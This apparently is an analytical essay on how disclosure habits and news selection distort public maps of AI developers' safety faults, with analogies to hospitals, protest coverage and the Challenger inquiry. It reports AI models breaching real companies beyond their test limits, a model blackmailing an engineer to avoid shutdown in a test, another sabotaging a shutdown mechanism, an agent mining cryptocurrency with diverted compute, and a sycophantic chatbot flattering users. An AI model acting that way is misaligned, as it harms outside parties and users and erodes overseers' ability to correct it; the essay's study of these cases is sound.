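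Google made sure that the three affected companies knew about the incidents but, unlike Anthropic, decided that the public didn't need to know, because the models had caused no damage. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that Google kept the incidents private until the newspaper asked about them. It also quotes Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor. He disagreed with Google and thought the important fact was that models were carrying out real attacks outside the limits of their task.

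Google's reasoning is defensible as a rule for notifying victims, but it's a poor rule for learning how well test environments contain a model, because a harmless breach is as informative about containment as a damaging one.

The law probably wouldn't have forced any of these disclosures. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes the lawyer Mackenzie Arnold, who thought even the Hugging Face breach didn't seem to qualify as a reportable incident under state law in California, New York or Illinois. If he is right, these faults became public because a company chose to publish them or someone else published them first.

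### A map drawn on 1 August

Someone who compiled a map on 1 August 2026 from everything then public would have had these totals for incidents of this kind:

| Developer | Public by 1 August | Public later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 more: the January incident and the UK government test |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 more: the unnamed website |
| Meta | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 0 | 3, all from May |

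Anthropic clearly looked the worst, while Meta and Google appeared to have no faults. Readers at the time had no way to know otherwise. On 31 July Fortune (2026) called Anthropic the second major AI lab that month to disclose such a hack. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised its clients that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was a fair reading of the evidence, but within seven weeks the number of developers known to have had such an incident had doubled.

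Google's count of zero was wrong on the day, because its three incidents had happened in May. Irregular told Google about them around the time Anthropic was publishing its own incidents. Meta's count of zero may have been right or wrong, because its statement didn't include the date of the breach.

Of the three developers with incidents from Irregular's tests that summer and a known route to disclosure, Anthropic had the most entries because it had gone through its own records. Meta and Google learned of their incidents from the contractor, and both left it to reporters to publish first. A naive reader of these entries would infer an order of disclosure close to the reverse of the real one.

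Anthropic's two extra incidents also suggest that it had not simply been thorough. Anthropic explained that its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and that it noticed them only while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The UK AI Security Institute found the other incident in its own testing, for which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That incident therefore belongs in a separate category from the accidental connections, but a simple tally would count them together.

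A developer's incident count can also jump without any new misbehaviour. On 16 September, two days before Google's confirmation, OpenAI released a framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of models acting against their developers' intentions. A tracker that counts entries by publication date would show an unusually high number of incidents for OpenAI that week.

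### Incidents in the AI Safety Index

Scorecards mix self-disclosed faults with externally found ones. A self-disclosed fault is one that the developer found or confirmed, then published before outsiders did. An externally found fault is one that a victim, reporter, court, researcher or government made public first.

The Future of Life Institute added an indicator called "Major Safety Incidents & Response" to the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. For each company, the staff list publicly reported incidents in which a product caused serious actual or potential harm, and describe how the company responded. These are some of the entries:

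| Developer | Case | How it became public | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Hackers used its coding tool in an espionage campaign | Anthropic published a report | Self-disclosed |
| Alibaba Cloud | An agent called ROME diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training | Alibaba's researchers described it in a paper | Self-disclosed |
| DeepSeek | An unsecured database exposed more than a million records | The security company Wiz found it | Externally found |
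| Z.ai | Its chatbot collected more data than users had authorised | A Chinese government cybersecurity centre named it | Externally found |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT allegedly contributed to a 16-year-old's suicide | His parents sued | Externally found |
| Meta | Its chief executive allegedly approved romantic chatbots for minors | Court filings became public | Externally found |

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about thirty organizations and breached a few. It banned the accounts, notified victims and published its findings. Critics complained that the report lacked the technical detail other security experts would need to check it. Publishing therefore added both the misuse and the criticism of the report to Anthropic's public record.

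ROME is the only incident on Alibaba's sheet, and it is there because the company's own researchers described it in a paper. If they had left it out, reviewers would probably have seen no incidents for Alibaba. DeepSeek never replied to Wiz's messages, although someone locked down the database within about half an hour. DeepSeek still got an entry because Wiz, not DeepSeek, controlled the evidence.

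A company can still earn credit under the indicator, because reviewers are supposed to consider whether it was open about an incident and corrected it. Elsewhere, the institute praises Alibaba for being more transparent than its peers about its models' misbehaviour. But reviewers choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether publishing the ROME case helped or hurt Alibaba.

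Evidence about responses may also be attributed to the wrong company. The sheet's ROME entry lists survey answers about emergency drills and a 24-hour duty roster, but Alibaba didn't return the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did return it and whose entry is just above. If so, a reviewer who trusted the sheet would have credited Alibaba with Z.ai's emergency planning.

Anthropic's January and April incidents and Google's May incidents all happened before the index's June cutoff, but none of them appears in it. The institute acknowledges that its reliance on documented incidents likely understates the scope of harm.

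### The Claude Opus 4 headlines

Some entries on a developer's record are test results rather than ordinary failures. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. One test put the model in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to reveal the affair if the company shut it down. The testers had designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone.

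The headlines were about a model that would scheme and blackmail. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) reported that people on social media said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. She thought this backlash would likely lead other companies to publish less about their own models.

That prediction is reasonable, but the examples in her article can't confirm it. She mentions that Google published a thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. These events took place in March and April, before the Opus 4 coverage, so the backlash couldn't have caused them. The companies already had other reasons to withhold information.

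The events of 2026 are mixed evidence. Google's silence about its May incidents fits the prediction. But Anthropic published its intrusions after taking the bad publicity, and OpenAI volunteered six cases in September. Perhaps some companies expect a reputation for candour to outweigh the bad headlines. They may also have expected the facts to come out anyway.

Goldman's article also reports that around the same time, an outside firm called Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. A mapper would then have had an alarming test result for each company, one from the developer and one from an outsider. These results don't show which model was more likely to misbehave, because the two groups ran different tests.

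Punishing disclosure may also lead companies to look less hard for problems. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, points out that companies can hide unfavorable evidence or fail to look for it. In the invented example above, looking less hard would lower A's detection rate as well as its publication rate. The loss is worse than when a company hides evidence, because evidence that nobody collected can't come out later in a lawsuit. The essay proposes that developers publish regular risk reports that include incidents and mistakes, and that independent experts check what the company has removed. A fixed duty to report would make each disclosure less risky for the company.

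### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have the same problem because they depend on staff to report their own mistakes. Researchers have compared hospitals' reporting rates with other measures of quality.

Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors on eight nursing units in two hospitals. Over six months, investigators gathered errors from patients' charts and from staff, who also completed a survey about their unit's leadership and working relationships. Detected errors ranged from about 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days. Units with better-rated managers and relationships tended to have higher rates, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected.

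She suspected that nurses on those units were more willing to talk about errors. To check, a second researcher observed the units and interviewed their staff without knowing the units' error rates or survey results. His ranking of the units by how openly people discussed mistakes closely matched the ranking by detected errors.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had made. The units with high rates could have been both more open and more error-prone. Still, the blind ranking makes it hard to attribute the tenfold spread to differences in the quality of care.

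In *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals*, Allen Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) analysed a much larger sample, consisting of reports from all acute hospitals in England to a national system for patient-safety incidents. Reporting rates rose steadily over the 18 months after a hospital joined the system. Care is unlikely to have deteriorated everywhere just after joining, so most of the rise was probably staff getting used to reporting. Hospitals with higher rates had better staff-survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings from the public body that handled negligence claims. But the study found no apparent link between reporting rates and standardised mortality ratios, which compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its mix of patients.

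In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues analysed 5,879,954 reports that English acute hospitals had sent to the same system over ten years. In 70.3% of them the patient came to no harm, and in 0.9% the person reporting judged that the incident had caused severe harm or death. Reporting rates had no significant association with mortality or patient satisfaction. Hospitals with more reports had fewer litigation claims per bed. Staff reported more where they thought that reports stayed confidential and that managers gave feedback, though these correlations were weak (0.26 at most). Howell and colleagues concluded that reporting rates should not be used to judge a hospital's safety.

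These studies don't support the opposite rule, that more reports mean a safer hospital. If high reporting reliably made hospitals safer, the mortality figures might show some sign of it. But most hospital deaths have nothing to do with errors, so a real benefit could be too small to show up in those figures.

Incident counts are probably less reliable for AI developers than for hospitals. A nurse's report goes to a confidential system, whereas a developer's disclosure can be in the news the same day, so developers have more reason to hold back. English hospitals also file hundreds of thousands of reports a year on broadly similar work, while a map of AI developers might contain three intrusions at one company and one at another. With numbers that small, one company's decision to publish its incidents can reverse the order.

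### How to read a fault count

The number of faults on the record depends on three quantities:

recorded faults = exposure × fault rate × inclusion probability

Exposure is how much activity could have gone wrong, such as the number of test runs, and the fault rate is how often it did. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two developers each have 20 recorded faults. The first ran 1,000 tests with a fault rate of 4% and an inclusion probability of 50%, and the second ran 10,000 tests with a fault rate of 1% and an inclusion probability of 20%. The first developer's fault rate is four times the second's, even though their counts are identical. A mapper who wants to compare fault rates therefore has to record something about exposure and inclusion probability as well.

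Labeling each fault by who found it helps because the mix of self-disclosed and externally found faults gives some indication of how likely a company's faults are to enter the record. In the example that opens this section, A published 40 of its 100 faults and B published 4. Suppose outsiders then expose a tenth of the faults each company left unpublished, and compilers again capture 80% of the public faults. A gets about 5 externally found entries on top of its 32 self-disclosed ones, and B gets about 8 on top of its 3. About 87% of A's entries are then self-disclosed, compared with 29% of B's, which should make a reader suspect that B's short list is misleading.

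Comparing only the externally found entries isn't fair either. B has more of them than A, although their faults are equal, because A had already published many faults that outsiders might otherwise have found. If outsiders examine both companies equally hard, these counts are still closer to the truth than the totals.

A single label can't show who detected a fault, when the developer knew and who published first, so a good record has a separate field for each. For Google's May incidents, the fields would list Irregular as the detector, the end of July as the date Google knew, and the Wall Street Journal, in September, as the first publisher. Hugging Face published the attack on its systems and OpenAI published the cause, so the mapper should keep both dates. Meta confirmed its breach on the day The Information reported it. Without a field for the first publisher, that confirmation would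 look much like Anthropic's voluntary disclosure the week before.

The number of known incidents depends partly on how hard anyone looked. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and identified six affected runs, which it grouped into three incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search, after which the known total was four incidents. The larger search is some evidence that there is no fifth, but weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Anthropic's first search had also seemed thorough.

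Readers most need to know how many runs were checked when the reported number of faults is zero. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a reviewer checks *n* runs and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That limit would be 3% for 100 runs and about 0.002% for 141,006. If nobody has checked, *n* is zero and the rule gives no limit. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the search would catch any fault present.

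Anthropic's six affected runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. The press reports on Google's three cases don't include the number of runs, so a mapper can't calculate Google's rate. It would be higher than Anthropic's if Google had run 20,000 comparable tests, and lower if it had run a million.

Insurers need the same adjustment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) plots the ratio of incidents to usage for frontier AI and discusses biases in both figures. Its recommendations include mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised reporting database. The adjustment matters more each year, because a company whose usage triples can have more incidents even as each use becomes safer.

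A developer that publishes every near miss will have many trivial entries, as English hospitals do, and a total would give a harmless one the same weight as a disaster. A mapper could therefore record how serious each incident was. For the 2026 intrusions, this could include whether the model changed anything on the victim's systems and whether it stopped once it had reason to think those systems were real. According to Google, its model stopped in all three cases. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting that it had reached a real company, and The Information reported that Meta's model altered the victim's internal environment. On these accounts, Google, which kept quiet for longest, may have had some of the milder incidents, but these reports don't independently confirm its description of its own model's behavior.

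The public evidence differs more sharply on what each developer did next. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the Hugging Face breach, and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. In its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Anthropic published an assessment of its four incidents and set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards. Meta promised a full retrospective. Google gave a statement to reporters who already had the story.

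### Whether this excuses bad actors

Someone whose systems an AI agent has broken into might find this too generous to developers that disclose their faults. A developer could harm outsiders, write a candid blog post and look better than a developer that harmed nobody. A company might also disclose tactically, publishing small faults to distract from a large one or admitting a fault only after a reporter asks about it.

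The corrections don't remove any fault from the record or make it less serious, though. An intrusion counts the same whoever publishes it. The corrections change what we infer about faults the public hasn't seen, which mostly counts against companies that conceal things. Google's three intrusions should go on the map at full severity, with a separate entry for the seven weeks in which the company knew about them and didn't tell the public, which left it with a clean record in a raw count on 1 August.

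Other fields already reduce penalties for self-reported violations without erasing the violations. In the United States, pilots can report their own safety violations to a confidential system run by NASA. If the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reports it promptly, the aviation regulator can waive the penalty while still finding that a violation took place. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Under American sentencing guidelines, a company that reports its own offense gets a reduced penalty for doing so only if it came forward before there was an imminent threat of exposure. Meta's statement of 5 August would fail that test, because The Information had already published. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July fits the test much better, but the contractor knew about the incidents and worked for several of Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic may have expected the story to come out.

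The objection is strongest against selective disclosure, which a mapper can't detect from labels alone. If a company publishes nine minor faults and hides a serious one, its record will look good until somebody finds the tenth. The mapper should then check when the company learned of the hidden fault. If it already knew while publishing the other nine, those disclosures are poor evidence of openness, and the mapper should no longer treat them as a reason to trust the company's silence elsewhere.

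## Why crises fill the record and routine decisions drop out

Hugging Face could report the attack on its systems because it was the victim, but most decisions on a governance map have no victim to report them. If an executive approves a launch that goes well, nobody complains and no court asks for the emails. Public maps therefore have far more detail about a few dramatic weeks than about the rest of the year.

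### What makes an event news

Journalism students learn criteria for judging whether something is worth reporting. *How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (Oliver and Myers, 1999) gives a standard list: the importance of the issue and the number of people it affects, human drama, conflict, the unusual, timeliness, and closeness to the audience.

*Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (Ortiz, Myers and colleagues, 2005) reviews studies that compare newspapers with other records to see which events get reported. The most consistent result is that more intense events get more coverage. Intensity can mean a bigger crowd, more injuries or arrests, or more damage. Events are also more likely to be covered if they involve conflict or famous or notorious participants. Because events compete for space, the same event is less likely to be covered in a busy week.

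The sudden dismissal of a famous chief executive meets nearly all of these criteria, but a committee's routine decision to release a model after reading a test report meets almost none, although it may affect far more people.

Reporters also need sources. Staff at AI developers usually owe their employer confidentiality, so talking to a journalist is risky. An employee who thinks the company has betrayed its mission might take that risk, but hardly anyone would do so to report that a review finished on time.

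A public crisis opens more routes for information to get out. Investors sue, regulators demand documents, the board hires a law firm, former employees give interviews, and the company writes its own account. To use invented figures, suppose each of these five routes has a 30% chance of revealing a particular meeting. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A routine meeting might have only one route, a mention by the company, with a 3% chance of happening. Real routes aren't independent, because the people involved use each other's material, as when lawyers read news reports or authors read court files.

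### Incident databases sample the news

The AI Incident Database collects press reports, so it reflects what the press chooses to cover. Richards and colleagues expect the press to report surprising or controversial incidents and to miss harms that nobody has yet investigated or clearly described. Volunteers then submit only a small fraction of what the press publishes, almost all in English.

The length of an entry isn't a good measure of public attention either. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that the search for more articles on an incident ended when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that seven submitters, one of them listed as "Anonymous", accounted for 70% of the database's 657 incidents in May 2024. The Guardian was the most common source, with 143 reports.

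These habits affect what the databases seem to show about developers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified what went wrong in 499 incidents from this database and a similar one, AIAAIC. An incident could involve several failures.

| Where the failure arose | Number | Typical case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | 301 | Someone commits fraud with a deepfake |
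| Development and evaluation | 118 | A chatbot invents facts |
| Design | 112 | A developer trains on people's data without consent |
| Release | 9 | A developer fails to foresee a plausible use |

The release category contains only two kinds of failure, poor explanation of a model's limits and failure to anticipate how people would use it. It has no code for a launch that an executive approved too early, so it can't establish that developers rarely make mistakes when they release a model. Li and colleagues also warn that the press may overreport sensational harms such as deepfakes, while problems in design, development and safeguards may go underreported, partly because companies have no duty or incentive to publish them.

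Both databases also leave out gradual changes, such as a review process that gets slightly laxer every quarter, because they define an incident as a single event.

Larger collections have the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor, and still lists reporting bias among the main threats to its results.

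### Police records of demonstrations in Washington

To measure bias in the news, researchers need a list of events from another source. Protest researchers have used police files. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and three national television networks. The records include permits, which the authorities keep whether or not a reporter attends.

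*Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, a German article about the same demonstrations, counts 1,209 officially approved protests in 1982 and 1,856 in 1991. More than half had fewer than 25 participants, and the media ignored most of them completely.

*From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) puts the share that got any coverage at roughly 2%, or about 61 of the 3,065 protests. That figure is a passing remark and may be too low, because the paper also analyses 635 separate reports of protests, which would mean about ten reports for every protest covered. Even if the true share were several times higher, the press would still have missed the great majority.

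McCarthy and colleagues then modelled how a demonstration's form, context and purpose changed its chance of coverage. The two strongest predictors were its size and whether its issue was already getting media attention. In 1991, for example, a protest had a better chance of coverage if it concerned the Gulf War. Smith and colleagues later wrote that size had little bearing on coverage, but the wider research reviewed by Ortiz and colleagues supports the earlier result.

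Existing attention probably affects coverage of AI too. A small security breach at an AI developer in August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, was much more likely to make the news than the same breach a year earlier. A rise in reported breaches could therefore be partly due to reporters' greater interest.

A complete list of events makes the bias measurable because it includes those that got no coverage. Suppose a city's permit records list 10 large protests and 1,000 small ones, and its newspaper covers 8 of the large ones and 20 of the small ones. Someone who read only the newspaper would think that 29% of protests (8 of 28) were large, when the true share is about 1%. The permit records show that the newspaper covers 80% of large protests and 2% of small ones. Dividing the newspaper's counts by those rates gives the true totals of 10 (8 / 0.8) and 1,000 (20 / 0.02).

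Coverage rates from one place may not apply in another. Oliver and Myers found that local newspapers covered 32% of the 382 public events in a year of police records from a small American city. The newspapers favoured large events and events involving conflict, much like the national media in Washington, but also events with business sponsors and central locations. Ortiz and colleagues argue that these biases vary so much between newspapers, periods and places that correction often fails. In a 2004 review, however, the sociologist Jennifer Earl and colleagues judged newspaper data largely sound if researchers use them carefully.

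Police files have gaps too, because officers don't record everything. In a later phase of the Washington project, the researchers planned to observe some demonstrations in person, according to Grantome, a database of research grants.

Selection can also change a study's conclusions. Myers and Caniglia (2004), in *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, started with 1,114 race-related disorders that at least one American newspaper had reported in 1968 and 1969. The New York Times and the Washington Post together covered fewer than half. In April 1968 the Times reported the student occupation of Columbia University, in New York, which led to more than 1,000 arrests. It didn't report violence in Cincinnati the same month that left two people dead and 20 seriously injured. When Myers and Caniglia repeated earlier studies of what predicts rioting using only the disorders that the two papers had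 covered, some results changed substantially.

Conflict affects the content of coverage as well as its amount. Smith and colleagues found that when a protest involved arrests, violence or a counter-demonstration, reporters wrote more about the event itself and less about the issue behind it. Coverage of a dispute inside an AI developer may likewise report who opposed whom without explaining how the company approves a model.

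### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed chief executive Sam Altman and said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

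Few corporate decisions are so well documented. Reporters reconstructed the five days almost hour by hour. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, gave her account in an interview that May. In 2025, Ilya Sutskever, another director, testified under oath in a lawsuit by Elon Musk about a 52-page memo on Altman that he had written for his colleagues.

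Eleven days before the firing, OpenAI had announced a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Outsiders learned almost nothing at the time about who had approved it. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), later reported that Altman had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need to go before a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he said he didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

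If this account is right, it describes the kind of decision that belongs on a governance map. The decision became public because it was one of the complaints about Altman that reached the directors. If they had dropped the matter, the public would probably never have heard of it.

### Emergency power and everyday power

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but employees and an investor with no board vote got the decision reversed. These events seem to reveal who really controlled the company. Nobody could have learned this from its charter, or from a year in which the board and staff agreed.

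The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a general version of this argument in 1958. He thought the way to test whether a group rules is to examine important decisions on which it disagrees with others and see whether it usually gets its way. When everyone wants the same thing, the outcome can't show whose wishes counted.

People may have power in an emergency that they can't use on an ordinary day. Seven hundred people might threaten to resign over the removal of their chief executive, when their jobs and the value of their shares are at stake, but they won't do it to get another week of tests before a launch. Whoever sets the launch calendar may have more influence than Microsoft over whether that week is added. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a related criticism of Dahl in 1962. They argued that powerful people can prevent an issue from becoming an open dispute, so a researcher who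 studies only disputes will miss some of their power.

Emergency power can still affect everyday decisions if people anticipate its use. A director who remembers November 2023 may hesitate to overrule a chief executive whom the staff support. This is plausible, but testing it requires evidence from ordinary decisions. Until then, the map could include the staff's power with a note that they used it once, over a dismissal, but it shouldn't show a permanent arrow from the staff to launch approvals. OpenAI's board also changed because of the crisis, so even a perfect account of those five days describes a control structure that no longer exists.

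### Choosing cases by how they ended

Researchers are drawn to crises because something clearly went wrong. But looking only at failures can't show what causes them, because the same conditions may have been present when nothing failed.

The space shuttle Challenger is the best-known example. On the evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather would stop rubber rings, called O-rings, from sealing the joints of the booster rockets. They looked at the earlier flights with O-ring damage, which had launched at joint temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, and saw no clear pattern. The next morning was far colder than that of any previous launch. An O-ring seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

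The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The seven damaged flights were almost evenly split between cooler and warmer weather. The missing information was in the 17 undamaged flights, which all launched in warmer weather.

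A mapper can make the same mistake with launches. Suppose a developer releases 100 updates, five go badly, and testers had objected to four of those five. Whether it is reasonable to blame the company for ignoring its testers depends on how many of the other 95 they objected to. If they objected to 40 of the 100 updates, the blame is reasonable, because 10% of the updates they objected to went badly, compared with fewer than 2% of the rest. If they objected to 80, the failure rate was 5% with or without an objection, so the objections did not help predict failures. A mapper needs records of the 95 uneventful launches to tell these cases apart, because the five failures look the same in both.

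### The ordinary decisions a map needs

Routine decisions do occasionally become public. These are the main types, with real examples where they exist:

| Decision | What a mapper wants to know | How one became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch approval | Who gave the order, and over what objections | OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 and explained its decision |
| Threshold judgment | How close the model was to a danger level, and who decided | Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution |
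| Waiver or missed requirement | Who allowed it, and for how long | Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a set of tests three days late |
| Test schedule | Whether the testers or the launch date determined the time available | The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week |
| Computing power and staff | Whether safety teams got what the company promised them | Fortune reported in May 2024 that an OpenAI safety team never received the 20% of computing power the company had pledged |
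| Quiet delay or cancellation | Whether safety, quality or cost was the reason | Usually it doesn't |

The two Anthropic disclosures were safe to make, since one concerned a precaution and the other a minor lapse. The two press reports were more damaging and relied on people who had worked at OpenAI. Fortune published its report within days of when the safety team's two leaders resigned. So even the examples of routine decisions lean towards conflict in press reports and good news in company disclosures.

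Quiet cancellations matter, though they almost never appear in the public record. If a safety team persuades an executive to drop a release, that decision is the best evidence of the team's power, but nobody outside the company has heard of the product. A map that omits such cases will make the team look weaker than it is. Decisions about models that only the company's own staff use are even harder to observe.

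### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually full account of an ordinary launch judgment. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

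OpenAI had run automated tests of the updated model's skills, such as maths and coding, and checked the model against its safety requirements. Internal experts had also chatted with it, a step that staff call "vibe checks". Then a small share of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, yet no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

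Part of the cause was a reward that OpenAI had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test relied on similar ratings, so it had much the same weakness as the training.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

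The most useful thing to know about a control structure is which evidence could have stopped the launch. The tests that could have stopped it mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI tracked other problems, such as deception, but mainly to measure its progress. It has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment.

The account uses "we" for whoever made the decision, so a mapper can't tell whether it was a product manager or the chief executive. It omits how many testers had doubts and whether those doubts reached the person who approved the launch. Hindsight also makes the doubts look more significant. If testers think something is slightly off before most launches, an executive would have had little reason to stop this one.

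None of this would have come out if users had put up with the update's flattery. This was one of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI expected users to find it fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it proactively, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. It publishes system cards only for "big new launches". The public knows little about the decisions to launch the other four updates.

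OpenAI and its staff gave several accounts of the update within days of withdrawing it. In a first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed an overemphasis on short-term feedback. The longer account followed on 2 May. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects further statements by OpenAI staff, including a post on X in which the model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, also answered questions on Reddit.

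### What the Challenger inquiry uncovered

An official inquiry can go much further back than a company's own account. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) using the records of the Challenger investigation, which included more than 100,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of interviews with the people involved.

Vaughan concluded from the documents that the decision to launch grew out of years of earlier risk assessments, rather than misconduct the night before. She had expected to find misconduct, like the many people who believed that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules that night. Engineers had first found O-ring damage in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recommended that flights continue. When damage appeared again, the earlier approvals made it look normal,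 so they accepted a little more of it. People gradually came to treat as routine something they would have rejected at the start, which Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

In 1985 NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-ring problem, and a manager then waived it for every later flight. Vaughan at first thought waivers violated the rules, but later learned that they were a normal procedure within them, with paperwork and a technical justification. A mapper who sees a single waiver at an AI developer could make the same mistake. To interpret it, they would need to know how often the company grants waivers and on what grounds.

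Vaughan's work is the best argument for studying crises, because the investigation preserved records of years of ordinary approvals that nobody would otherwise have read. Richards and colleagues give a smaller example from AI. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, transport investigators published detailed reports, and another researcher used the public record to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational ones. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no such reports.

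But the Challenger investigation mainly preserved the approvals about the booster joints. During the same years, insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank, and NASA kept approving flights. Those approvals got little public attention until February 2003, when foam damage destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed another seven people. The Columbia investigators found that NASA had gradually come to accept the foam as a maintenance problem. Someone who mapped NASA's safety decisions from the 1986 records alone would have mostly missed the decisions about foam.

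### Starting from a list of decisions

The Washington researchers began with the permits and then looked for news coverage. Similarly, a mapper can list the decisions a developer must have made and then search for evidence of each one.

Every model release and every revision of a company's safety framework needs somebody's approval. If the framework covers the model being released, somebody also has to judge whether the model has reached a danger threshold. The mapper can compile the releases and revisions from announcements, change logs and archived web pages, then search system cards, company posts, court exhibits, regulatory filings and press reports and record what they find about each decision. For each type of decision, they should report the share for which they found no trace.

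As a rough illustration, the table lists OpenAI's releases from the launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 to the rollback on 28 April 2025. It leaves out image, video and voice products, and groups models that launched together.

| Releases | Number | OpenAI published its tests and judgment | Evidence of doubts or rushed testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a system card: GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, o3 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
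| Without one: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Major updates to GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **9** | **3** |
| **Share with no trace** | | **40%** | **80%** |

The two cases of rushed testing are the original GPT-4o and o3. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to check o3. The third case is the sycophantic update. A thorough search might find more, so 80% is a rough figure. The figure also doesn't show that testers were content with the other 12 releases, because the public evidence would look the same if they had objected to all of them.

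The result also depends on when the mapper searches. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card almost three months after launch and the one for deep research about three weeks after. It explained the April update only after withdrawing it. On the launch dates, the share without published tests and judgment was therefore 60%, not 40%. The share also depends on the coding rules. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 had no system card because it wasn't a frontier model. If a mapper counts that statement as a trace of the threshold judgment, the 40% falls to 33%.

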